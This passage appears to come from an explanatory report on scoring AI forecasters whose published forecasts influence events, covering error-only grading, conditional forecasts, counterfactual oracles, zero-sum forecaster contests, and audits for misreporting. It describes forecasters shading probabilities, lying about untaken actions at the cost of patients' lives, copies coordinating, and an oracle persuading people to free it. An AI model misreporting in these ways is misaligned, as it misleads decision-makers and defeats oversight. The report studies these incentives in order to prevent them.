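Exponential rules also require a limit on the slope of people's response to the forecast, and a response that jumps has no such limit. Boeken and colleagues prove that a grader who can't rule out such jumps has no useful ordinary scoring rule. Their theorem concerns forecasts that give a separate probability for each action people might take. It covers any rule under which a somewhat false report about a predictable event can score better than an honest report about an unpredictable one. It doesn't cover a rule that gives the same score whatever happens, but such a rule gives the forecaster no reason to be honest.

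Boeken and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions. The event has a 50% chance after the first action and a 25% chance after the second. People choose the second only if the forecaster puts the event at 40% or less after the first and at 40% or more after the second. An honest forecaster publishes 50% and 25%, so people take the first action, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster that publishes 40% for both leads people to take the second action and gets a better expected score of 0.21, although both numbers are false.

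Random behaviour doesn't remove the temptation to publish a false forecast. If people ignore the forecast a third of the time and toss a coin to choose an action instead, the honest forecaster's expected score is about 0.24 and the dishonest forecaster's is about 0.22, where lower is better.

Nobody is likely to behave in exactly this way. The proof uses an even stranger response, in which people switch actions only if the forecaster publishes one particular false number. The theorem therefore shows what can go wrong when a grader knows nothing about the audience, but not how often forecasters will face audiences that respond this way. It doesn't contradict the result on exponential rules, which assumes that small changes in the forecast have small effects.

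### Grading only the error

Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem in their own theorem by replacing the ordinary score. Only the uncertainty term in the expected Brier score gives a forecaster a reason to steer, so they score only the error, (r − f(r))². In the petrol town, the honest report of 70% then has a penalty of zero, and the report of 85% has a penalty of 0.011. In the example with two actions, the honest forecaster's penalty is again zero, and the penalty for publishing 40% for both is 0.0225.

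The grader can't calculate the error directly because it sees outcomes, not f(r). But it can estimate the error if the forecaster publishes the same probability in several comparable places. Let n be the number of places and m the fraction of them in which the event happened. The estimate is

(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The part before the minus sign overestimates the error on average, because luck moves m away from f(r) even when the forecast is exactly right. The part after the minus sign subtracts the average effect of that luck. The estimate can be far off in any one case, but it is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true error.

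Suppose five towns all respond like the original petrol town, and the forecaster publishes the same number in each. The table gives its penalty for every possible result, with the chance of that result:

| Towns that run dry | Chance if it publishes 70% | Penalty | Chance if it publishes 85% | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.49 | 0.1% | 0.7225 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 0.21 | 1.6% | 0.3825 |
| 2 | 13.2% | 0.03 | 9.2% | 0.1425 |
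| 3 | 30.9% | −0.05 | 26.9% | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 36.0% | −0.03 | 39.3% | −0.0375 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.09 | 22.9% | 0.0225 |
| Average | | 0 | | 0.011 |

(A negative penalty means the outcomes matched the forecast more closely than they usually would by chance.) The exaggerating forecaster does better than the honest one if four or five towns run dry but worse on average, whereas under the Brier score it would do better on average.

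The subtraction matters in small groups. If a grader only squared the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency across five towns, a fifth of the uncertainty would remain in the score, and the best report would be about 72.5%. With 100 towns, the best report would be 70.1%. Boeken and colleagues simulated groups of 2 to 46 outcomes and confirmed that the corrected estimate is right on average at every size, while the uncorrected estimate's bias shrinks as the group grows.

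Boeken and colleagues also point out that noise in the estimate doesn't affect the incentive, because only the average matters to a forecaster that maximises its expected score. The noise does matter to a developer comparing finished models, who would need about 300 towns for each model before the expected difference between the 70% and 85% forecasters reached two standard errors.

### What the grader has to get right

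Error-based grading asks less of the grader than Chan's audits or the exponential rules in one respect, since it requires no knowledge of p or the slope. But the towns must be independent and alike. With two outcomes, the estimate simplifies to

(y₁ − r)(y₂ − r),

where each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. With more outcomes, it is the average of this product over all pairs. If the two towns are independent and each has the chance f(r), the average product is the squared error, because good and bad luck cancel.

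If the towns share their luck, the cancellation is incomplete. A strike by tanker drivers, for example, could empty the petrol stations in every town at once. If ρ is the correlation between any two towns' outcomes, the expected penalty becomes

(r − f(r))² + ρ × f(r)(1 − f(r)).

The formula again rewards predictability, but the reward is multiplied by the correlation ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the petrol forecaster's best report is about 77%. If all the towns always run dry together, the formula becomes the Brier score again and the best report is 85%.

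The grader also has to choose the groups itself. Suppose a forecaster that can't influence either of two events believes that one has a 20% chance and the other an 80% chance. If it publishes 50% for both and gets the grader to pair them, its expected penalty is (0.2 − 0.5)(0.8 − 0.5) = −0.09, which is lower than the zero it would expect for honest forecasts, each graded in a group of truly similar events.

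Even with well-chosen groups, the forecaster has no incentive to learn more. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of zero whether the event is nearly certain or a coin toss. If the grader samples days at random, a forecaster who publishes only the local frequency of rain every morning also expects a penalty of zero. A reader commenting on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post about the same problem, suspected that a "skill-free" scoring rule could produce honest predictions. Grading only the error comes close to this idea, but it doesn't reward skill. The grader would have to encourage research in some other way, without rewarding predictability again.

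The method also removes the forecaster's preference among fixed points. For the bank, reports of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected penalty of zero. This improves on a rule that pushes the forecaster towards a bank run, but it doesn't protect the depositors. Because the honest reports are tied, a tiny outside benefit, such as a gain on the owner's investments, could decide which one the forecaster publishes.

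If no fixed point exists, error-based grading can't produce a correct forecast. In the Covid-19 example, where policymakers act on any forecast above one half, a forecast of 50% gets the smallest penalty. Policymakers don't act at 50%, so many cases are certain to follow and the forecast is 50 points too low.

### Events that happen only once

The estimate divides by n − 1, so it doesn't exist for a single outcome, and no other formula can replace it. With one outcome, the grader can only set one penalty for "yes" and another for "no", so the expected penalty for any given report is a straight-line function of the event's chance, while the squared error is a curved function of it. Two independent outcomes make it possible to estimate the squared error, because the chance that both events happen is f(r)².

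This excludes many of the forecasts that matter most. A presidential election happens once, and the grader can't run it again with the same forecast to see how often each candidate wins. Grouping it with earlier elections would mix different candidates, electorates and levels of trust in the forecaster. The failure of a particular large bank raises the same problem.

A grader can still use an exponential rule for a single yes-or-no event, and the rule is less extreme if the forecast has little influence. If the grader knows that the slope is at most 0.1, the balanced version of the rule, with K at 10, keeps the published number within one point of the resulting chance, compared with five points for the Brier score. It penalises small errors at 90% about 27 times as heavily as at 50%, while for the logarithmic score the ratio is about three. But the guarantee holds only if the slope is within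 that limit, and nobody has reliably measured the slope for an election.

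## Does it help to make forecasts conditional, withhold some, or set forecasters against each other?

Several researchers mostly keep the scoring formula but change the forecaster's situation. They ask the forecaster for a separate probability for each way people might respond, grade only the forecasts that nobody read, or reward it for beating a rival.

### A probability for each response

A *conditional forecast* gives a separate probability of an outcome for each action people might take. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects temperatures under several air pollution scenarios without predicting which will happen.

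Suppose, as before, that the share of drivers in the petrol town who fill up is 0.2 + 0.4r, where r is the published probability. The chance of a shortage is then 0.34 plus 0.75 times that share. The forecaster could say that the chance is 49% if 20% of drivers fill up, 70% if 48% do, and 79% if 60% do, instead of publishing a single number. Drivers' reactions to these figures would determine which one applies, but couldn't make any of them wrong.

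Making the forecast conditional on the response also works in the Covid-19 example, where no single number can be correct. A forecaster can correctly say that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast can affect the event only through the response.

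That condition is hard to meet. If the oil company also reads the forecast and sends extra tankers, a forecast that depends only on what drivers do can still affect whether it comes true. Hudson (2025) gives a more everyday example in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify the dish. If the forecaster predicts a poor meal at one of them, the diner might order something cheap there and not enjoy it.

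Conditional forecasts also leave readers to guess which condition will hold. A driver who sees the three figures still doesn't know how many others will fill up, and a public forecast of that share would again affect the outcome it predicts.

### Lying about the action not taken

A forecaster that can't change whether its conditional forecasts are true may still change which one the grader checks. Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson and Boeken et al. both use. Suppose a town can try to prevent a petrol shortage either by hiring extra lorries, which has a 50% chance of working, or by rationing, which has a 25% chance. The town chooses the option with the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives a Brier score only for that option.

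If the forecaster is honest, the town hires the lorries and the expected score is 0.25. If it publishes 20% for the lorries and 25% for rationing, the town chooses rationing and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The record then looks perfect, because the forecast for rationing was right and the town never tested the forecast for the lorries.

Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem affects every *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that doesn't treat some outcomes as better than others. If the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no such rule can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead it to the right one.

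Hudson illustrates this with a hypothetical intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster that publishes a single number gets its best expected score by publishing exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any number above the threshold.

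Conditional forecasts let the doctors compare a 90% chance of death without extra care to a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the doctors give the extra care and the forecaster's expected score is 0.16, where lower is better. If it falsely claims that extra care would raise the chance of death above 90%, the doctors withhold the care and the expected score is 0.09. The lie improves the score by 0.07 and leads to 70 more deaths per 100 patients.

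Competition among traders doesn't automatically help. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the result of each option and the market cancels bets on the options not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third.

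The market rewards traders for improving on the previous forecast. If the last trader honestly corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader gains nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

### Sometimes taking the other action

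Chen and colleagues fix the incentive by giving every option some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker chooses partly at random, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability with which it chose that option. An unlikely option is scored less often but counts for more when it is chosen, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose the town takes the option with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other once in ten. An honest forecaster expects a total penalty of 0.4375, the sum of its expected Brier scores for the two options (0.25 + 0.1875). If it publishes 20% for the lorries, the town hires them only once in ten, but the penalty is then ten times as large. The lorries now contribute 0.34, which raises the total to 0.5275, so lying makes the score worse.

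The drawback is that the town sometimes knowingly takes the worse option, which lowers its chance of avoiding a shortage from 50% to 47.5%. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who wants strict incentives for honesty about every option must give each one some chance of being chosen, however bad its forecast.

A smaller chance of withholding extra care harms fewer patients but makes the scores noisier. If the hospital withheld extra care from 1% of these patients at random, about 0.7 more patients in every 100 would die. The hospital would need 10,000 patients to see 100 outcomes without extra care, and each of those outcomes would be given 100 times the weight in the forecaster's score. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option at random and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices.

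Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether a grader who doesn't know those probabilities could estimate the weights without bias. Their own method, which grades only the error, needs no weights, but it needs at least two outcomes for each action people take. Neither method suits a public forecast that thousands of drivers read, because nobody can make them decide at random whether to fill up.

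### Paying for good results

A decision-maker who won't choose at random can pay the forecaster for results instead. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, an expert recommends an action, the decision-maker follows the recommendation, and the expert holds shares in the result, so the expert gains when the decision-maker succeeds.

Selling shares at different prices can also get a forecaster to reveal its probability. Suppose the town offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if it avoids a shortage. The first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. If the forecaster recommends the lorries and believes they have a 50% chance of preventing a shortage, it should buy 50 shares, because any further share would cost more than it is worth on average. Its expected profit is $12.25. If it recommends rationing, which it believes has a 25% chance, it should buy only 25 shares, for an expected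 profit of $3.00. It therefore does best by recommending the lorries, and the number of shares it buys reveals its 50% estimate.

With shares at every possible price, this is equivalent to a Brier score with one full point taken off the penalty whenever the town avoids a shortage. The forecaster can still gain by making some outcomes more likely, but now only those the town wants.

This payment is safe when the forecaster's only influence is a recommendation. If the public reacts to the number itself, the payment encourages the forecaster to shade it with good intentions. In the original petrol town, where f(r) = 0.49 + 0.3r, a forecaster paid this way would publish 47.5% to calm drivers, and the chance of a shortage would be about 63%. Shortages would be less likely than under the honest forecast of 70%, but the published number would be about 16 points too low.

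Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, in general, the expert has a strict incentive to reveal the best action and how good its result will be on average, but not to reveal anything more. An extra reward for forecasting the details could tempt the expert to recommend an action whose details are easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues show that a small accuracy bonus avoids this problem when the decision-maker knows that any two actions differ in value by at least some minimum. A bonus smaller than that minimum can't make up for recommending a worse action.

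A decision-maker could also split the job between two forecasters. The first would recommend an action and be paid according to how well the action turns out. The second would then forecast what that action will lead to and be paid by an ordinary proper scoring rule. The second forecaster can't influence the choice, because the first has already made it.

When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting any of them *short-sell* the project, that is, bet that it will go badly. An expert with such a bet would profit from a bad decision.

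All these payments require the decision-maker to put a value on every outcome. Hudson considers this the main weakness, because people find it hard to state everything they care about, and an outcome might change what they value or their ability to report it. A city deciding how to handle an epidemic would have to agree on how to value deaths, lost schooling and closed businesses before it could pay its forecaster.

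### How good are AI systems at conditional questions?

Correct incentives don't help much if the forecaster can't answer the question. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that the best AI systems do about as well as superforecasters on ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. They didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question means.

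In November 2026, experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters on such questions, and wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. They expected gradual improvement and were working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within months. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to their customers.

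A good conditional forecast can still mislead someone making a decision. Alexander imagines asking in 2025 whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer might be yes because a bad economy in 2026 helps them win and then continues into 2027. A voter wants a *causal* forecast, which compares what would happen under each election result if everything else were the same.

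One approach is to add more conditions, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. Researchers can rarely check conditional forecasts against real events, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*. There, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on repeatedly to find the true chance of an outcome under each choice.

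### Grading only unread forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose asking the ordinary question but hiding some of the answers. As a worst case, they assume a forecaster so capable that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle*, the forecaster produces its forecast before a random draw determines whether anybody will see it. Usually people do, and the forecaster's reward is zero whatever happens. On rare occasions, called *erasure events*, nobody sees the forecast. An automatic system records it, waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule.

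The forecaster therefore earns a reward only when its number can't have influenced anyone, so frightening readers doesn't affect the reward. When the forecaster is rewarded, the event's chance doesn't depend on the number, so McCarthy's assumption holds and honesty gives the best expected score.

Suppose the petrol forecaster's number is hidden one week in twenty, and the chance of a shortage is again 55% when the town sees no forecast. In the hidden weeks, reporting 55% has an expected Brier score of about 0.25, while reporting 85% has one of about 0.34. The forecaster therefore reports 55%. In the other nineteen weeks, that forecast is 10.5 percentage points too low, as it would be from a model that doesn't account for readers' reactions.

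The published forecast is therefore wrong by the standard of the honest report, although it correctly gives the chance of a shortage if nobody sees the forecast. Readers who don't know this will underestimate the danger, and those who do must work out the effect of publication for themselves.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a forecast was hidden, each company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When it was public, the company earned 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The only correct public forecast for that company would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

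For some warnings, people need to know the chance of the event if no forecast is published. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that lead us to prevent what they describe. Suppose the disease outbreak whose chance is 0.4 − 0.6r also has a 40% chance if people read nothing. A counterfactual oracle would publish 40%, people would get vaccinated, and the chance would fall to 16%. The oracle would not choose its number to scare people, and "40% if nobody is warned" would be true.

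For this design to work, the grader must be able to measure the outcome even when the answer is hidden. A hospital that asks whether a treatment will work, for example, has to give the treatment even if it never sees the answer. People also can't consult a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then predict what happens after they read the second one's answer. Ordinary competition between forecasters creates the same problem. If a town reads five AI forecasts and one is hidden, the hidden forecaster predicts what happens after people read the other four.

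Hiding forecasts also means hiding some real warnings, and the forecaster learns only from the hidden cases. If a developer hides one forecast in twenty, it needs 2,000 towns to collect 100 graded outcomes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which people always receive the answer. The system plans as though its answers might be erased, but the erasures happen only in its internal model of the world. Its accuracy then depends on how well that model represents a world without the forecast.

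Training on past questions resembles a series of erasure events, since nobody could have acted on the model's answers. But a counterfactual oracle's reward rule still applies after deployment, so even a forecaster that works out how it will be scored has nothing to gain from steering outcomes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting the oracle to a short list of approved answers, which leaves little room for a persuasive message. But even an answer as short as a single probability can start a bank run. They therefore advise against using this design where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

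### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's proposal keeps conditional forecasts and lets the decision-maker always take the best action. At least two forecasters answer the same question, and each receives its ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores. The resulting scores add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses.

The Brier score shows why this removes the incentive to steer. If the event's chance after the chosen action is q, and two forecasters report r₁ and r₂ for that action, the first one's expected penalty is

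(r₁ − q)² − (r₂ − q)².

Subtracting one forecaster's score from the other's cancels the uncertainty term q(1 − q), which appears in both. Neither forecaster can then get ahead by making the event more predictable. Grading only the error has the same effect but needs several similar outcomes, whereas subtracting the scores works even for an event that happens once.

The decision-maker also needs a suitable way to combine the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and then takes the action that looks best. In the hospital example, if both forecasters falsely say that 95% of patients would die with extra care, the doctors withhold it and both forecasters score zero. But either forecaster could report the true 20%. The doctors would then give extra care, and the honest forecaster would beat its rival by (0.95 − 0.2)², or about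 0.56.

Overstating how well an action will work fails for a similar reason. If one forecaster makes a poor action look excellent, the doctors choose it, and a rival that gave the true figure wins.

Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, it is an equilibrium for all of them to report honestly, meaning none can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest. This avoids the problem Othman and Sandholm found for a single forecaster.

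Forecasts for the other actions may still be false. In the hospital, both forecasters could say that 25% of patients would die without extra care, when the true figure is 90%. The doctors would still give the care, but they would think it barely mattered. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can make honesty strictly better for more actions by choosing partly at random, and that the random choice needs to include only actions the decision-maker would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Chen and colleagues' method requires some chance of taking even the worst action.

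A second theorem shows that a symmetric score can give these guarantees, whatever the decision-maker's preferences, only if it is a zero-sum contest of this form. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

A decision-maker can also handle a large number of possible actions by splitting them into two groups, asking for forecasts of what will happen if it chooses from each group, keeping the better group and repeating. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 actions. Hudson proves that this search preserves the incentive for honesty.

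Subtracting the rival's score can also help with an ordinary public forecast. Suppose the petrol town's news service publishes the average of two forecasts and scores each forecaster relative to the other. If both report 70%, neither can gain by exaggerating. If one moved to 85%, it would raise the average to 77.5% and the chance of a shortage to about 72%, but it would score about 0.016 worse than its rival.

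### The training experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences then chose among the actions, favouring those whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Hudson designed the training to account for how each forecast changed the decision, which ordinary gradient training doesn't do.

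Models trained without competition learned to steer the decision-maker toward actions that were easy to predict, which made them the most accurate of all on the actions it took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept rising, and the differences were statistically significant.

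A second experiment tested remedies on models that had already learned to steer. One remedy stopped the training procedure from taking account of the forecast's influence. Another was a zero-sum contest between two slightly different forecasts from the same model, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the network. The contest removed more of the steering and worked faster. A contest between two identical forecasts did about as well as ignoring the influence, as expected mathematically, because the two procedures change the model in nearly the same way.

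The main results held when Hudson used the Brier score instead of the logarithmic score, added more forecasters, or first trained the models on historical data. But the simulated decision-maker followed a fixed rule, and the models were much simpler than the language models people now use for forecasting. The experiments show that the incentive works in training, although they didn't test it on a forecaster that can reason about its rivals.

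### Different information and identical copies

Hudson's theorem assumes that the forecasters share the same information. If they don't, one can gain by lying. Suppose both know that extra lorries have a 60% chance of preventing a shortage. One has evidence that rationing has a 50% chance, while its rival believes the chance is 30%. If both are honest, the town hires the lorries and the forecasters tie. But the better-informed forecaster can publish 61% for rationing, which leads the town to choose rationing instead. That forecaster then wins by 0.2² − 0.11², or about 0.028, because 61% is still closer to 50% than its rival's honest 30% is. The town's chance of avoiding a shortage falls from 60% to 50%.

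A forecaster with better information can therefore gain by steering people towards the subjects its rival understands least. Hudson lists this assumption as the main theoretical gap, but notes that the forecasts in the experiments differed slightly from each other and this did not lead to dishonesty.

Two copies of one model would have nearly the same information, but they might coordinate. Their combined score is always zero, so they neither gain nor lose by lying together. The two hospital forecasters that both publish 95% score zero, just as two honest ones would. The arrangement relies on each copy forecasting honestly to win the 0.56 when the other lies.

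A copy might not see that as an option. If it expects the other copy to reason exactly as it does, it may conclude that both will give the same report, whatever it chooses. Some participants in Naito and Shirado's experiments may have reasoned similarly when they gave up a guaranteed dollar because an AI might have predicted their choice. Since matching reports score zero, a forecaster that reasons this way would expect the same score whatever it reported, and a small outside interest, such as its owner's profits, could decide its report.

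This worry applies to a model that takes its copies into account when it chooses a report. A training step that holds the rival's forecast fixed, as Hudson's did, still rewards the more accurate report. Using models from different developers would make coordination harder, but the models would also have less similar information.

Letting forecasters coordinate can sometimes help. If the decision-maker averages three or more forecasts, the forecasters may all understate how good the best action is, by so much that no single one can correct the decision. Hudson's 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that the decision-maker will choose the best action if groups of forecasters can act together, because the others can then jointly expose a dishonest forecaster and gain at its expense.

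### Markets of small traders

A market with many traders can keep its price close to an honest forecast without a zero-sum score. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which each trader submits a probability and receives a strictly proper score. The market publishes the average, giving more weight to traders with more capital, and the public reacts to it. A trader with 1% of the capital can barely move the price, so its score depends almost entirely on accuracy.

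With the Brier score, a trader's forecast differs from the resulting chance by its share of the capital times the slope of f times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the petrol town, equally large traders would produce these prices:

| Number of traders | Market price | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| 100 | 70.1% | 70.0% |

A single large trader undermines this. Suppose one trader holds half of the capital and fifty others hold 1% each. The large trader reports about 74.5% and the small ones 70.9%, so the price is 72.7% and the chance of a shortage is 70.8%. The small traders' forecasts are more accurate than the price. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that readers might therefore prefer to look at individual forecasts, but if everyone did so, the price would no longer influence the public.

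A trader's size depends on how much money it controls, however many accounts it uses. One AI system trading through a hundred accounts to maximise their combined score would behave like the single trader in the first row. Competition protects readers here for much the same reason that it limits bookmakers' margins, and in both cases it fails when one firm dominates.

The model also simplifies real markets by assuming that all traders know the response function, submit their forecasts at the same time, and have no private information or stake in the event outside the market. Oesterheld and colleagues don't prove that an equilibrium always exists, and they leave repeated trading to future work. Using many small traders also isn't a good way to select among several correct forecasts. In the bank example, a price near 90% can persist because no small trader can gain by reporting anything much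 lower.

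## How could outsiders tell that a deployed forecaster is misreporting?

Suppose the petrol forecaster keeps publishing an 85% chance of a shortage while its rivals publish 70%, and the stations run dry in 74.5% of those weeks. The forecaster may be shading, publishing 85% when its own estimate is 74.5%. Its own estimate may be 85%, and too high. Or 85% may have been the chance of a shortage if nobody acted, and the oil company sent extra tankers after reading the forecast. If the stations had run dry in 85% of those weeks, the forecaster would probably have differed from its rivals because it had private information, such as early news of a drivers' strike.

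Only the forecaster that shades its probabilities is misreporting. As Hoga and Lehmann point out, nobody can observe a forecaster's true expectations, so an auditor has to look for patterns that would appear under shading but not under the innocent explanations.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Checking calibration requires only the published numbers and the outcomes, but it can require a lot of them. If an event has a chance q, the frequency an auditor observes in n independent cases has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). Auditors might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real gap (80% *power*). The gap between the published probability r and q must then be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 guard against false alarms and 0.84 provide the power. This gives

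n = 2.8² × q(1 − q) / (r − q)².

For the petrol forecaster, n is 7.84 × 0.745 × 0.255 / 0.105², or about 135 forecasts. In Levitt's football data, visiting favourites covered the spread 46.7% of the time instead of 50%, so n is 7.84 × 0.467 × 0.533 / 0.033², or about 1,800 games. The league played roughly 70 such games a season, so an auditor starting with no data would need about 25 seasons.

The number of forecasts needed grows quickly as readers' reactions get weaker. The table assumes an honest report of 70% and a forecaster that publishes whatever gets the best expected Brier score:

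| Slope of the response | Published | Actual chance | Gap in points | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 | 135 |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 5.3 | 560 |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.25% | 2.25 | 3,200 |

A forecaster with little influence is therefore hard to catch, but it also does little harm. In the last row, the forecaster raises the chance of a shortage by only a quarter of a percentage point.

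These figures assume independent outcomes. If the outcomes in each pair of towns have a correlation of just 0.02, forecasts for a single week give an auditor no more information than 50 independent cases would, however many towns there are. The auditor therefore has to collect forecasts over many weeks. Repeated forecasts of the same event can't replace these, because they all share one outcome. Hoga and Lehmann's forecasters often updated their numbers, but the result held when the analysis was repeated with only one forecast per person per event.

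The auditor also has to group forecasts by the published number. The petrol forecaster publishes 15% in towns with better deliveries, where the actual chance is 25.5%, but across equal numbers of both kinds of town its errors cancel out. The average Brier score wouldn't reveal the misreporting either, because this forecaster scores better than an honest one. If the forecaster publishes the same number in several comparable places, the auditor could instead use the estimate that Boeken and colleagues designed, which measures only the error.

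Even a clear calibration gap doesn't prove that the forecaster had a more accurate estimate than the one it published. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested several simple automated forecasters on 1,077 ForecastBench questions. Their average calibration gaps ranged from about 2 to 12 percentage points, with the largest from a simplified imitation of the AIA Forecaster. Some were as badly calibrated as the petrol forecaster, even though they had no audience to influence.

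Outsiders also can't use calibration to detect a forecaster that chooses a convenient fixed point, such as 90% instead of 10% for a bank run, because the outcomes match the forecasts either way. Perdomo showed that a forecaster that influences events can also pass stricter tests, such as separate checks on large and small banks.

### Errors that follow the audience's habits

Levitt's study suggests checking the direction of a forecaster's errors. A bookmaker that simply misjudged teams would overrate some popular teams and underrate others. If its errors consistently make it more money, given how its customers bet, honest misjudgement is a less likely explanation.

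The test is stronger if the errors are larger where the habit is stronger, as they were across Levitt's four types of team. His contestants also picked favourites more often in the first half of the season than in the second (63.4% against 56.3%). Over 21 seasons, favourites covered the spread slightly less often in the first half (47.7% against 48.5%). Shading would produce a difference in this direction, but this one is small enough to be luck.

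To apply this to an AI forecaster, an auditor needs a separate measure of what the audience likes. For example, a news site's click records might show that readers open alarming forecasts about food prices but ignore those about shipping. The auditor could then take all the forecasts of 60% and compare how often the events happened in each subject. If the food events happened 55% of the time and the shipping events 60%, the auditor would need about 1,500 of these forecasts on each subject to detect the difference reliably.

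Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model may share its readers' fears about food prices. Its honest errors would then follow the audience's habits, just as misreporting would. Levitt's logic works best for a forecaster known to be better informed than its audience.

Hoga and Lehmann reduced this problem by comparing each forecaster's results on two kinds of question. Miscalibration added 0.0023 to the average Brier score on questions with a fixed date, where forecasters had no reason to exaggerate out of impatience, and about 0.011 on questions that could resolve early. The petrol forecaster's error is also 0.011.

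An auditor could make the same comparison between questions that a forecast can influence and questions that it can't. If events the forecaster puts at 85% happen 74.5% of the time for petrol shortages but 85% of the time for July temperatures, general overconfidence doesn't explain the gap. The auditor would need about 230 forecasts of each kind, compared with 135 for a simple calibration check, because chance affects the results in both groups. The two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty or subject, as Hoga and Lehmann's did, and weighting by topic only partly corrects for this.

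### Working back from errors to motives

Economists have a more general method for inferring what a forecaster was trying to achieve. The usual tests of forecast rationality assume that the forecaster minimises squared error. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, instead assume that the forecaster is rational but has unknown preferences about errors, and estimate those preferences from its record.

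An earlier version of the work, by Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, sets out the family of possible preferences. If e is the outcome minus the forecast, the forecaster's loss is

α|e|ᵖ when the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − α)|e|ᵖ when it is below.

When α is 0.5, errors in both directions count equally. With p = 1, the best forecast is the number that the outcome falls below with probability α, so an auditor can estimate α from the share of outcomes that fall below their forecasts. If a river ends up below its forecast height on 80 of 100 occasions, α is about 0.8, and the forecaster has acted as though an underestimate were four times as bad as an overestimate of the same size.

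The method can also show that no fixed preference explains the forecasts. If the forecaster's preference for avoiding underestimates were constant, the river would end up below the forecast about 80% of the time, regardless of what was known beforehand. If the river instead ended up below the forecast 95% of the time when the forecaster's owner was selling flood insurance and 65% of the time otherwise, the auditor could reject a constant α.

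Elliott and his co-authors applied the method to the budget deficit forecasts that the International Monetary Fund and the OECD made for seven large economies. The results of the rationality tests changed significantly when the tests allowed for forecasters who consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, add that the standard tests have little ability to distinguish such a forecaster from an irrational one. An auditor who finds a bias therefore can't assume that the forecaster is incompetent.

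They built the method for quantities such as deficits, but the same idea works for probabilities. An auditor can work out how many times as heavily a forecaster seems to count errors on "yes" outcomes as errors on "no" outcomes by dividing the published odds by the actual odds:

w = [r / (1 − r)] / [q / (1 − q)].

In the original petrol town, w is 5.67/2.92, or about 1.9. In the town with better deliveries, w is about 0.5. A forecaster that was only guarding against missed shortages would have a w above 1 in both towns, so the auditor can rule out that explanation.

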